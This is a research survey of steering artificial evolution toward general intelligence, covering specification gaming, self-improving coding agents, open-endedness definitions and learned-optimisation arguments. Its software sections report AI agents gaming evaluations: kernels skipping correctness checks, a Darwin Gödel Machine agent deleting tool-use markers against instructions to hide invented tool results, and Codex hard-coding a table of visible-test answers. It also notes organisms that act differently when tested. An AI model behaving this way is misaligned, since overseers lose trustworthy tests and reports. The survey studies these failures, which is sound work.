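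In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with artificial evolution, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write that exploits are often easier to find than solutions. One anecdote suggests why. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light, and expected them to steer by slowing one wheel. Many spun toward the light instead. Steering needs a delicate balance between the wheels, so very few genomes produce it, whereas a huge number produce spinning. Spinning was a good solution, and in some ways sturdier than steering, but a search favours behaviours that are common and score well even when the designer would reject them.

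### Why general intelligence is hard to test for

General intelligence has no agreed test. Its definition requires breadth but doesn't specify which domains count or how many problems to set in each. Any real test has a finite number of problems, and a candidate can pass it without general intelligence. If the test has 10,000 fixed questions, a table of 10,000 stored answers gets full marks. The table would fail if the questions changed every generation, but a collection of special tricks might still cover every kind of question the designer knows how to write.

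A correct answer is also weak evidence of how a candidate reached it. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* cites a finding by Epoch AI that language models often guessed the answers to advanced mathematics questions without doing all the intended reasoning.

Even a test for one ingredient of intelligence can be passed without it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kai Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune tried to evolve neural networks that learn. Each simulated animal met a series of objects, some edible and some poisonous. The researchers changed which were edible in every generation so that no animal could inherit the answer. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what the animal sensed. The program always alternated food and poison, so an animal could eat correctly by doing the opposite of whatever had last brought a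 reward. The three specialists had missed this flaw even though their simulated world contained only a handful of objects. Putting the objects in random order fixed it.

In Avida, an artificial world where organisms earn processor time by completing computing tasks, Charles Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving faster reproduction. His program measured each mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them.

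Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as normal life. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could reproduce faster afterwards. Ofria finally stopped this by tracking how fast each lineage reproduced in its normal environment. His organisms were tiny programs that didn't understand what a test was. More intelligent candidates would have many more cues for telling a test from ordinary life, so they could evade a separate test for general intelligence even more easily.

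### Falling creatures, an empty list and a radio

In the best-known case, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would walk or move like snakes. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel farther. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

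Fixing a score can open another loophole. Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. They scored almost ten times as well as before, but did not jump.

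GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The evolved repair always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another project, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and the rest of the population received perfect scores.

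The evolved radio began with a designer's attempt to help the search get started. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution*, describe how Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors. Random transistor circuits almost never oscillate, so rewarding oscillation alone gave the search nothing to build on. He therefore also rewarded the strength of any output, even noise. For signals above 60 hertz, the fitness function was

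a + k × (L/H) × (F − |F − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency and F the target of 25,000 hertz. L and H are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 quick measurements, so L/H rewards steadiness, and k is a constant.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. However, some circuits with high scores were not oscillators. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough for the two thousandths of a second that the measurements took. Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

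Layzell's problem would be far worse for a designer trying to evolve general intelligence. Simple nervous systems would all score zero on a direct test of it, so the designer would have to reward something easier, such as memory or quick reactions, and each substitute could have its own loophole.

The researchers in these cases could see what went wrong by watching a creature fall or reading an empty list. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg produced working repairs after people improved the tests. But a designer evolving early minds might have no obvious way to tell a bundle of narrow tricks from the beginnings of general ability.

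### Recent cases in software

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that combined evolutionary search with language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they exploited the evaluation. Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. A flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

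*Kevin* (2025) explains a flaw of this kind in KernelBench, a set of tests for such programs. The evaluation ran a correct reference program immediately before the candidate, so the candidate could receive the same memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists an extreme version in which the kernel does nothing and therefore runs very fast. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) reports fake speedups of 50 to 120 times from kernels that exploited loopholes in KernelBench.

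A second case comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes coding agents that rewrite their own code and are selected partly on test scores. The language model behind the agents sometimes wrote as if it had used a software tool and made up the results. To remove this fault, the researchers made the program record special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. An agent lost points if the markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool call.

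One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two rounds of changes. Against instructions, it had removed the markers from its records, so the check had nothing to detect and the model could go on inventing results. The runner-up scored 1.67 and had partly solved the problem of invented results. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification. When the code was left visible, agents gamed the check more often.

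The clearest case from 2026 is in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked coding agents to build large programs, showing them one set of tests and keeping another hidden. In one run, the coding agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute. A search program kept alternative versions and had Codex develop the ones that scored best. This resembles evolution, except that a language model makes the changes, which are far from random.

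An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. For a later version, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. This version looked up each program in the table and printed the stored result. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program chose it over the real compiler.

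### How often it happens

Case reports can't show how often selection meets the stated target but misses the intended one. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a collection of "greatest hits", and people don't submit stories about fitness functions that worked. The scientific literature is biased the other way, because researchers usually correct a faulty score, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is the most common surprise in their field, but they leave it to future surveys to measure how common it is.

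More recent studies have measured this mismatch in coding agents. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by Zhao's team, had three language models improve programs through 100 rounds of changes. For kernels, the visible score measured how fast the kernel ran on its own, and the real score measured how fast a whole neural network using it trained. In 73.8 percent of cases, the visible score improved and the real one did not. For programming contest problems, where the real score came from a larger set of test cases, the figure was 46.8 percent.

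The mismatch on the kernel tasks grew with further selection. After 10 rounds, the share of tasks with a visible improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one, and after 100 rounds it was 57.8 points higher. We would expect this if the real gains come early and a longer search increasingly finds exploits.

These figures measure how often scores are misleading, whether or not the cause is cheating. A kernel may really run faster on its own but not speed up a full training run. *SpecBench* found that deliberate exploits like the table of answers were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test, each of which used a single feature, but only 35 percent of the hidden tests, which combined features. A program that passes a separate test for each mental skill could fail in the same way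 when a problem requires several skills at once.

Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 points to 9 for the database task, but widened it by 25 points for the compiler task. A compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote under constant human supervision also had a gap, passing 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Its developers had tested it on more than 900 programs, all valid, so nobody noticed that it also accepted invalid ones.

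Hidden tests are an obvious remedy, and some evidence suggests that selecting on them helps. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its own code for eight days and kept a new version only if it did better on data that the agent being rewritten never saw. They then tested the original and final agents on 38 kernel tasks that had played no part in the selection. The original agent gamed 21 of the tasks (55 percent) and the final one gamed 12 (32 percent), though 38 tasks is a small sample. The researchers don't know which changes caused the drop, but one accepted change was a standing reminder that hidden data would decide the score.

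Hidden tests are still finite, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and they become part of the selection rule once their results decide which candidates persist. Candidates that exploit a flaw in the tests will then spread even without access to them, just as Ofria's organisms did.

All of these rates come from Weco AI, a company that builds such agents, so they need independent confirmation. *EvilGenie* (2025), by other researchers, also observed explicit gaming by two of the three commercial coding agents it tested. The rates show that the problem is common in one modern form of selection, but they concern language models that already know a great deal about software and tests, so we can't infer from them how often it would occur in a population of simple artificial brains.

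### When nobody states a score

In a world where organisms only live, breed and die, there is no score to game. Whatever persists has fully satisfied the selection rule, so a parasite in Tierra is as successful as its host. A designer who wanted general intelligence could still end up with a thriving population of something like bacteria. The gap is now between the conditions the designer sets and what the designer hopes they will produce.

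Ecoffet and colleagues call the selection rule in such a world a speculative hypothesis about what will produce the desired result. They compare the designer to an economic regulator, who can set incentives but doesn't choose which goods are made.

A rule can also work against its purpose. Lehman and colleagues mention digital organisms that researchers allowed to evolve their own mutation rates, expecting this to help them adapt. Most mutations are harmful, so lineages with fewer of them did better in the short run. Selection reduced the rate to zero, and the populations lost their ability to adapt.

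Something similar happens to evolved computer programs, even when they have a score. No designer asks for code that does nothing, but the programs tend to fill up with it because a random change is then less likely to hit anything important, and more of their offspring work as well as they do. The score is only part of what determines which lineages persist.

Selection is also hard to aim because its results depend on history. A change can help at one time and harm at another, as with the citrate mutation in Lenski's bacteria, so a designer who adds a new food or predator to an artificial world may get different results depending on when it arrives. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring this by running a world for a while, copying it and continuing the copies with different random events. The more the copies diverge, the less a designer can predict from the starting conditions.

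People who intervene in real ecosystems face the same problem. Cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve. "Killer bees" resulted from an attempt to increase honey production. Both attempts used existing species and aimed for something far simpler than a new mental ability.

Some links between conditions and products are reliable, such as the link between a compass and foraging in the large Beach worlds. But Bejjani and colleagues found that link only by running many worlds and comparing the results. To learn in the same way which conditions lead to general intelligence, a designer would have to run many worlds long enough for it to appear, and even one such run may take more computation than is yet available.

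## Ways to steer the process without naming the outcome

A designer who can't score general intelligence can still control what the world contains, which organisms may breed, and which worlds keep running. Any of these choices can push evolution toward more intelligent organisms without defining intelligence. But a human goal usually guides at least one of them, and the method is only as good as the judgment behind that goal.

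### Worlds that set their own problems

Clune contrasts two routes to general AI. On the manual route, researchers invent components of intelligence such as memory, attention and planning one at a time, and someone eventually has to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. On the other route, researchers build an AI-generating algorithm, which starts from something simple and learns as much of the design as possible. Clune's main evidence, besides evolution itself, is the history of machine learning. In computer vision, programmers first wrote whole systems by hand, then wrote only the detectors for edges and textures and let a program learn to combine them. From about 2012 they let the program learn everything, which worked better.

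Clune's plan for an AI-generating algorithm has three "pillars": searching for network architectures, searching for the learning algorithms the networks use, and generating the environments in which they learn. He considers the third the hardest and least understood. It also reintroduces a goal, because whether an environment is effective depends on what it is supposed to teach. In 2019 Clune thought this approach was more likely than designing AI by hand to produce general AI first, though he was very uncertain. The strongest systems of 2026 don't fit either approach neatly, since people designed their training and much of what they learned came from human writing.

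Agents can also supply one another with new problems. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. Hiders earned 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the opposite score. Each game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. Agents earned no points for using boxes or ramps.

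After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. About 10 million games later, the hiders began locking the ramps away at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

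This is good evidence that competition can produce a series of problems that nobody wrote. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because the agents shared one neural network and trained by reinforcement learning on a stated reward. The researchers also built a world in which tools were useful, and a 10-point penalty discouraged agents from leaving it. When the researchers varied the layout less from game to game, fewer stages appeared.

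The reward in hide-and-seek can't measure general ability either, since beating a weak opponent earns as much as beating a strong one. For example, the hiders' reward was still falling after they had learned to stop the box riders. Baker and colleagues therefore tested the agents separately on skills such as navigation and construction. On several tests, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster or ended up better than untrained ones, but the differences were not large.

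### A low bar instead of a score

Under a minimal criterion, any organism that passes a low bar may reproduce, and it gains nothing by exceeding it. In the maze where the direct corridor ends at a wall and the open route starts southward, a rule such as "move at least five metres" would let robots that hit the wall and robots that head south breed equally. The robots on the right route would no longer be at a disadvantage, but they would have no advantage either. In a population of 1,000, a new variant that is neither better nor worse than the rest has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually taking over.

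Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution, which Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. One is the bar for reproducing. Evolution must also create new ways to pass that bar, as the first plants did for animals that could eat them. Individuals must make their own decisions about how to interact with the world, and the encoding must not limit how complex they can become. The second condition pushes evolution to keep changing, which a bar alone does not do. Jonathan Brant and Stanley later evolved robots and mazes together. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it, so each new maze gave the robots another way to qualify.

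The designer's goal enters through the choice of what organisms are required to do. If they only have to survive, simple organisms like bacteria can go on meeting the requirement for billions of years. A designer who requires learning has to write a test for it, and organisms may pass that test without learning, as they did in the experiment that always alternated food and poison.

### People as breeders

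People can also choose the parents of each generation. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment in which breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Breeders don't need to define tameness or know which genes affect it, as long as they can recognise it when they see it. The need to recognise the trait is also the method's main limit, because a breeder looking at simple worms can't tell which will have intelligent descendants.

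Human judgment is slow too. A visitor to Picbreeder who picked one of 15 images gave the program at most log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits of information. A person judging each of the 380 million games that led to box riding, at ten seconds a game, would need 120 years without a break.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest finding out which kinds of human input help most. Woolley and Stanley had already combined human choices with novelty search and found that the human input made the search more efficient. Another option is to train a model to predict what people would choose and use its predictions in place of most human judgments.

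### Models that judge what is interesting

*OMNI* (2023) uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to choose what an agent should learn next. Far more tasks are learnable than worthwhile, and nobody has a formula for what makes a task interesting. But people have written a great deal about what they find worth doing, so a model trained on that writing can approximate their judgment.

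In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the model also writes new tasks as program code. It receives a few related tasks from an archive and proposes another. A second check compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive to determine whether it is interestingly new. The check is separate because a growing archive eventually becomes too large for a single request, and because models are often better at evaluating a solution than producing one.

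*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to whole worlds. Its program, ASAL, runs artificial worlds with different settings and evaluates videos of the results using a vision-language model, which can relate images to text. ASAL can search for worlds that match a written description, worlds that keep producing new images, or a collection of worlds that differ as much as possible. It works on several kinds of simulation, including flocks of simulated birds and the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off.

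When ASAL searches for a particular result, a person still has to write the description. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) have a second model write it instead. This model receives images of the simulation's history and proposes the next target. The simulation has to match only the newest target in one version of the method, and the whole sequence of targets in the other.

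In these systems, the human goal is contained in the data that trained the judge. This makes judgments much easier to get, but the judge probably has the same blind spots as people. People happened to keep the crescent and the dish that led to the Picbreeder skull, but they might not have kept the ancestors of the brain, since few would have picked a sponge for its signalling proteins. ASAL's judge also works from images, so it can't distinguish a pattern that only looks like a living cell from one that works like a cell.

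### Who decides whether a process is open-ended

Researchers who want an open-ended process need a way to recognise one. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the process keep producing things an observer considers new. Hughes and colleagues also require these products, which they call artefacts, to be learnable, arguing that novelty is not enough because a screen of random static also keeps changing.

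In their definition, an observer examines the first t artefacts and uses them to predict a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the average error of that prediction. The process is novel if, for every t and every T after it, there is a still later artefact T′ with

ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Suppose an observer who has seen 10 artefacts predicts the 20th with an error of 5 and the 40th with an error of 8. The rise in error is a sign of novelty. If the observer can predict the 40th with an error of 3 after seeing 30 artefacts, the process is also learnable. Random static isn't novel in this sense, because once the observer knows its distribution, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because seeing the old channels doesn't help the observer predict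 the next one.

The same process can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could never learn from the designs, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them, but an engineering student would find them new and learnable. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want results that people can understand and use. The human goal therefore enters through the choice of observer and the choice of error measure, which determines which features count.

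Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Their definition has no observer. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts about the environment, θ. The bit-equivalent of a reward level r is the least information about θ that is enough to choose an action A with an average reward of at least r:

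B(r) = min I(θ; A)

Here I(θ; A) is how much information the action carries about θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose time-averaged bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time. An environment with only 1,024 possible actions can't be open-ended, because 10 bits are enough to specify any of them.

Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example amounts to an endless row of switches. The agent turns on as many as it likes and receives a reward equal to the sum of their values, plus noise. The values average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 16 percent of the switches are worth turning on. Turning on unfamiliar switches at random lowers the reward on average, but an agent that keeps learning which ones are good can always increase it.

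The definition needs no observer, but it still needs a designer, who supplies the reward and whose initial uncertainty about θ is the baseline for measuring information. In a world without a goal, the natural reward would be offspring, and the question would be whether leaving more of them keeps requiring more knowledge of the world. That requirement is closer than novelty is to what worlds such as Tierra lacked, but Zhu and Van Roy's results cover only bandit problems, which are far simpler than a world of competing organisms.

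Neither definition guarantees general intelligence. AlphaGo can only play Go, but Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that were new to human experts and that the experts could learn from.

### Coding agents that improve themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents gamed a check on their tool use, combines a low bar with a score. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. They begin with one agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the program picks a parent agent from an archive. The parent uses records of its own test results to propose an improvement, then makes the change in a copy of its code.

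A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. When the program later chooses parents, it favors agents with high scores and few working offspring, but any agent in the archive could be chosen.

The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test based on existing software projects, rose from 20 to 50 percent over 80 rounds. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the final agent solved 30.7 percent of the full set, up from 14.2. The agents had learned to edit parts of files instead of replacing them whole, and to make several attempts and pick the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

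The gains also carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the language model used during the search, the original agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. The agents therefore probably had not just learned to work around one model's quirks.

*Hyperagents* tries to remove a limit on this method. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself, which is reasonable for coding but not for a task such as writing poetry. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore put the part that does the task and the part that proposes improvements into one program, and let the program edit both. They ran each version five times on two tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. These are the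 median scores on test problems that the agents had not seen:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improvement method fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the underlying model couldn't judge papers, so the zeros exaggerate the gain. The difference between the full system and the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but nobody had to adapt the full system to each task. The comparison with the version without an archive also supports keeping weaker candidates as stepping stones.

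Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the ability to improve carries over to new tasks. They took improvers that had evolved on the first two tasks, prevented them from changing further, and used them to build agents that grade mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the median score had risen from 0 to 0.63, while the original improver produced no gain. The starting agents again failed on format, so part of what carried over may have been skill at fixing such problems. When the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, not a significant difference. Earlier experience therefore seems to have sped up improvement more than it raised the final score.

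In both systems, people set the goal by choosing the test's tasks and scoring. In the main experiments, the agents couldn't change how the program evaluated them or selected parents. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

Later systems have changed other parts of the method. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive each agent and its descendants are as a group, called a clade. This is a sensible way to value a stepping stone, but it works only once an agent has some descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses self-editing agents to develop optimisation algorithms. It scores each algorithm by comparing the improvement achieved with the largest improvement possible, so someone has to know the best answer to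 each test problem beforehand.

### When a program can check the answer

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a stated target. Language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator scores each version, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which versions to build on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator the "fitness function" and says that the user typically provides it.

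This works very well for problems whose answers a program can check. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. For example, it found a way for 593 spheres in 11 dimensions to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. A program can check that none overlap by measuring the distance between the spheres in each of the 175,528 pairs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes later uses that range from physics to electricity grids.

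Even in mathematics, experts can find it hard to specify what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes users who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They could at least recognise a valid solution, whereas nobody can recognise the early forms of general intelligence.

### Whether language models make it a different process

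Systems built on language models keep the cycle of variation, inheritance and selection, but their variation is not blind. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model trained on an enormous amount of human code proposes each mutation using a record of what went wrong, whereas a mutation in Tierra flips a random bit.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such agents on 16 problems in mathematics and programming. Each run had 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically only four to six changes away from the starting one. The most common change was to adjust a numerical setting, but changes that altered the program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in outside software were more likely to raise the score. About 30 percent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

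Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that only some of the gains reflect new algorithmic structure. Others can come from tuning an existing method, recombining ideas already in the model, or fitting the program too closely to the evaluator. They also cite research in which simple methods did as well as elaborate evolutionary ones.

These systems therefore test whether archives and selection help a proposer that already has a great deal of knowledge. The experiments without an archive suggest that they do, at least for self-editing agents, but they provide almost no evidence about whether blind variation and survival could produce such a proposer. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, the language model never changes. Evolution improves the tools and instructions around it, but the model had its general ability from the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite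 the code that trains the model, which would open more of that ability to selection.

### Many specialists or one generalist

An open-ended process might keep producing new abilities indefinitely but never combine them in one individual. Life on Earth has produced millions of species that do a few things well and only one with general intelligence. POET can also leave abilities spread across specialists, since each of its obstacle courses has its own walker.

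Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that the right kind of exploration leads to generality. They define generality relatively: agent A is more general than agent B on a set of tasks if A passes more of them and does at least as well as B on every task B passes. This definition is strict enough that if B plays excellent chess and nothing else, and A passes ten tasks but plays chess slightly worse, A doesn't count as more general, and neither would a person compared with a chess program.

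They argue that a learner will acquire a broad range of abilities if it remembers its old solutions and never stops finding new challenges. It should eventually overtake any learner that explores less well. They think it should look for challenges at the edge of what it can do, where it has the most to learn. On this view, large models trained on a fixed set of data will always have blind spots where the data has gaps.

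Jiang and colleagues' argument is sound for a single learner that keeps what it has learned, but evolution doesn't have to produce one. A population can preserve many solutions in separate specialists, none of which can do what the others do. Selection favours a generalist only if each individual faces many kinds of problem and the benefits of being able to handle them all outweigh the drawbacks. Jiang and colleagues therefore offer a good answer for a designer who has already decided to train one learner, but a much weaker one for goal-free evolution.

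Designers can make success depend on broad ability and decide how broad it must be, as they did in both Hyperagents and AdA. In the Hyperagents experiments, an agent that failed the early tests in either paper review or robot rewards wasn't tested further in either, so a pure specialist couldn't do well. AdA, a larger case described by Hughes and colleagues, trained one agent in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. The agent gradually learned to handle unfamiliar tasks with little or no practice, but it gained fewer new abilities after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this slowdown to the limited variety of the tasks and the limited size of the network.

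People are also specialists to some extent. Sigaud and colleagues point out that nobody lives long enough to master everything, so some people can solve problems that others can't. People are general mainly because they can learn, which an archive of finished solutions can't do, however large it grows.

### Testing whether anyone can steer it

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed several ways to measure how well people can steer an open-ended process, using small systems in which failures would do little harm. One is the forked run, which compares copies of the same world. Lenski's frozen bacteria already allow such comparisons in biology. For computers, Ecoffet and colleagues cite studies from 1998 and 2004 on the role of chance in artificial evolution, but these did not examine whether anyone could control the result.

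Pelleriti and colleagues have since done something similar with coding agents. Their software restores a saved point in a search and resends the same request to the language model ten times for each program they tested. The results tended to fall into two separate groups. This measures how repeatable a single improvement is. A full forked run would let each copy continue for many generations, giving small differences time to grow.

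A learned controller would test steering more directly. Researchers would give the controller an exact description of the outcome they wanted, such as a population in which most animals share food. It would set the conditions of survival or the breeding rules, observe what evolved and learn to make better choices. ASAL does part of this when it searches for a world that matches a description, but it has to search again for each new description. Bejjani and colleagues did part of it by hand when they compared worlds with and without a compass.

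If the controller succeeded, it would show that a world responds to steering. But the test assumes an exact description from the start, so it would not solve the problem of describing general intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest varying many conditions at once to find which have reliable effects.

Their avoidance benchmarks test whether a search can find what people want without ever producing certain things they don't want. In one version, an algorithm has to find good solutions of several desired types without finding any good solution of a forbidden type. In a simpler version, novelty search has to discover as many robot behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that crashes into a wall.

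The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents rely on containment instead. Their agents run in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer with limits on time and access, and people monitor them. A sandbox limits the damage a bad agent can do, but it doesn't stop the search from producing one. To pass an avoidance benchmark, a search would have to predict which candidates are dangerous before running them, and this gets harder the less they resemble anything it has tried before.

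## What selection leaves in the aims of its products

If artificial evolution produced a general intelligence, its designer would still need to know what it wanted. Humans are the only example of evolved general intelligence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people mostly pursue food, sex, company and status for their own sake, and many use contraception. Domesticated animals provide evidence about deliberate selection, because people decided which of them reproduced.

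### The argument from contraception

Yudkowsky uses the example of human evolution to predict that a trained AI will not share its designers' aims. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes a passage from *AGI Ruin* in which he says that human behaviour still matched reproductive fitness just after farming began. It stopped matching later, when people began to reflect more on themselves and developed a great deal of technology, including contraception, much faster than natural selection could respond. Many of the conditions that had tied their desires to reproduction then disappeared at about the same time. By analogy, an AI might behave as intended throughout training but stop doing so once it became much more capable.

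Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain why such a gap might open. A plant follows fixed responses that selection has shaped, but a person can search through possible plans for one that serves a goal. Selection acts on what the person does and not directly on the goal. Let θ stand for an agent's inherited settings and π(θ) for the behaviour that best serves the aim those settings give it. If R is the selection rule, selection favours the θ with the highest

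R(π(θ))

Two agents with different aims but the same behaviour therefore do equally well. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same score. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why selection might favour a substitute aim over reproduction itself. First, a substitute needs less thought. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later, while a child who wants to avoid pain does not. Second, a substitute needs less inherited information. Early humans could see food and feel pain, but they could not perceive DNA, so an aim of spreading it would have required an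 inborn model of genetics.

The second reason is weaker for language models, because human writing contains a lot of information about what designers want. But a model can know what people want without sharing the aim, so this removes only one obstacle. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "evocative" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. They also call it, to some extent, an existence proof. It shows that selection can produce a capable agent whose aims differ from what selection favored, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

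### Whether reproduction was ever the target

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the claim that evolution optimised humans for fitness at all. Its main example is a breeder who prefers pale moths. Of the breeder's first 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of the light version of a gene, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. The breeder lets all of the first group reproduce, three quarters of the second and half of the third, leaving 80 parents. The light version's share of the gene pool rises from 60 to 67.5 percent.

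If each parent contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, each light copy in the original population leaves an average of 45 copies and each dark copy leaves 32.5. These are the two versions' fitnesses. Average fitness rises as the moths become paler, because the breeder accepts more of them. But the breeder is selecting for paleness, and the fitnesses only measure how strong that selection is.

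In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air got cleaner. The post argues that an AI developer, by contrast, can keep the same criterion throughout training. It concludes that the human case is, if anything, weak evidence that AIs will keep pursuing what their training selected for.

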